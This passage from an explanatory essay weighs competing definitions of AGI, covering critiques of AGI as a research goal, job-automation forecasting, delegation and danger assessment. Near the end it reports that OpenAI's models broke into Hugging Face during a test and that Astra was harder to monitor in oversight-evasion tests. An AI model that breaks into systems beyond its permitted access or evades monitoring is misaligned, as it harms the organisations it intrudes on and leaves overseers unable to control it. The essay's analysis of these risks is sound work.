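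A dispute about a word can also matter. As long as Microsoft's rights depended on a declaration of AGI, the meaning of "AGI" had financial consequences.

### Whether researchers should stop aiming at AGI

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers should give up AGI as a goal. They describe six traps:

- People who share a word wrongly believe that they share a goal.
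- Vague goals encourage bad science, because no experiment can clearly fail.
- Choices about values look like technical choices.
- Funding, fashion and luck decide which goals researchers pursue.
- Promises of generality let developers put off decisions about what a system is for and how to test it.
- Communities and academic fields outside AI have little say in what developers build.

They recommend that researchers name specific goals, pursue many different ones, and involve more kinds of people in choosing them.

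The events of September 2026 support the first point, since Brockman and Huang used the same term without showing that they meant the same thing by it. The clause in the Microsoft contract is an example of putting off a decision, because the companies signed before working out how anyone would know that AGI had arrived. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes the related complaint that AGI has become central to their marketing.

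Dropping the word "AGI" may not help, because the phrases used in its place are no more precise. Altman told a podcast that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term", but according to Information Age, he said that people at OpenAI talk instead about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Amodei replaced AGI with "powerful AI". The useful part of the proposal is its demand for specific goals, which researchers can meet whether or not they keep the word.

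Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has replied to such criticism that a term can be vague close up but still useful from afar. Walkers thirty miles from a mountain, for example, can agree to head for it and can tell whether they are getting closer. At its foot, they may find no clear line between the plain and the mountain, and they need a more detailed map.

Irving's reply is a good defence of how people used "AGI" in 2002, when nearly every AI system did one thing and the term pointed to a different direction for research. It is less useful for deciding whether Astra qualifies, because Astra is close enough to the goal that the question needs a more precise definition. The reply and the proposal are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because "AGI" can still give the public a rough idea of what the laboratories are trying to build, while researchers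 who test a particular model say which abilities they mean.

### A different standard for each purpose

People who choose a definition by its purpose might use the expert standard to forecast automation and judge danger, and the everyday standard to decide what to delegate and to understand minds, but each pairing is only partly right.

A standard based on work seems the natural choice for forecasting automation. Johnson objects to letting economic value define general intelligence, but the objection has little force if the aim is only to predict the economy. However, a small change in the definition, such as counting whole jobs instead of tasks, changes the forecast. Suppose an office has ten jobs with ten tasks each, and two machines can each do 90% of the tasks. If the first does nine tasks in every job, it can't take over any whole job, while if the second does every task in nine of the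 jobs, it can take over all nine.

Employers' choices matter too. Huxiu mentions a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff, but it also reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected. No single threshold for machines would have predicted both. The economist Basil Halperin suggests watching interest rates instead. He told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to real rates, so investors who expected AI to transform the economy would push rates far above their present level. This indicator doesn't require a definition of AGI, although government borrowing and many other things also affect interest rates.

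For deciding what to delegate, the everyday standard fits open-ended requests, because nobody can list everything a good assistant should take into account. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, the request was to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked for more than 13 minutes without a word, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. The everyday standard values that sort of judgement, though OpenAI chose the example.

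For a single well-defined task, neither standard helps much. The user needs to know how often the system succeeds at that task and how hard the result is to check. A 50% success rate is fine for a formal proof, because a computer can reject the failures and the system can try again, but it would be useless for booking a patient's operation. GPT-5.6 moved Halperin's playlists from one music service to another at his request, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

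Expert skill seems the right thing to measure when judging how dangerous a system is, but an average across many fields could hide a dangerous level of skill in one. OpenAI rated Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity. According to Axios, this means it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A model with the same skill that failed at law, medicine and housework would be just as dangerous to those systems, yet nowhere near AGI by either standard.

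Everyday judgement also affects how dangerous a system is. Most employees know, without needing a rule, that they may not break into another company to finish a piece of work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Understanding such limits is part of common sense, but no definition in the table measures whether a system respects them or how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

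The everyday standard is the better starting point for researchers who compare machines with people to understand minds, because it covers the abilities that all people share. But these researchers learn more from a machine's pattern of strengths and weaknesses than from whether it passes. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, which shows that language is a separate faculty in humans. Agüera y Arcas says that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. If he is right, the same ability can have a different structure in a machine, and a verdict on whether the machine had reached AGI would not reveal that difference.
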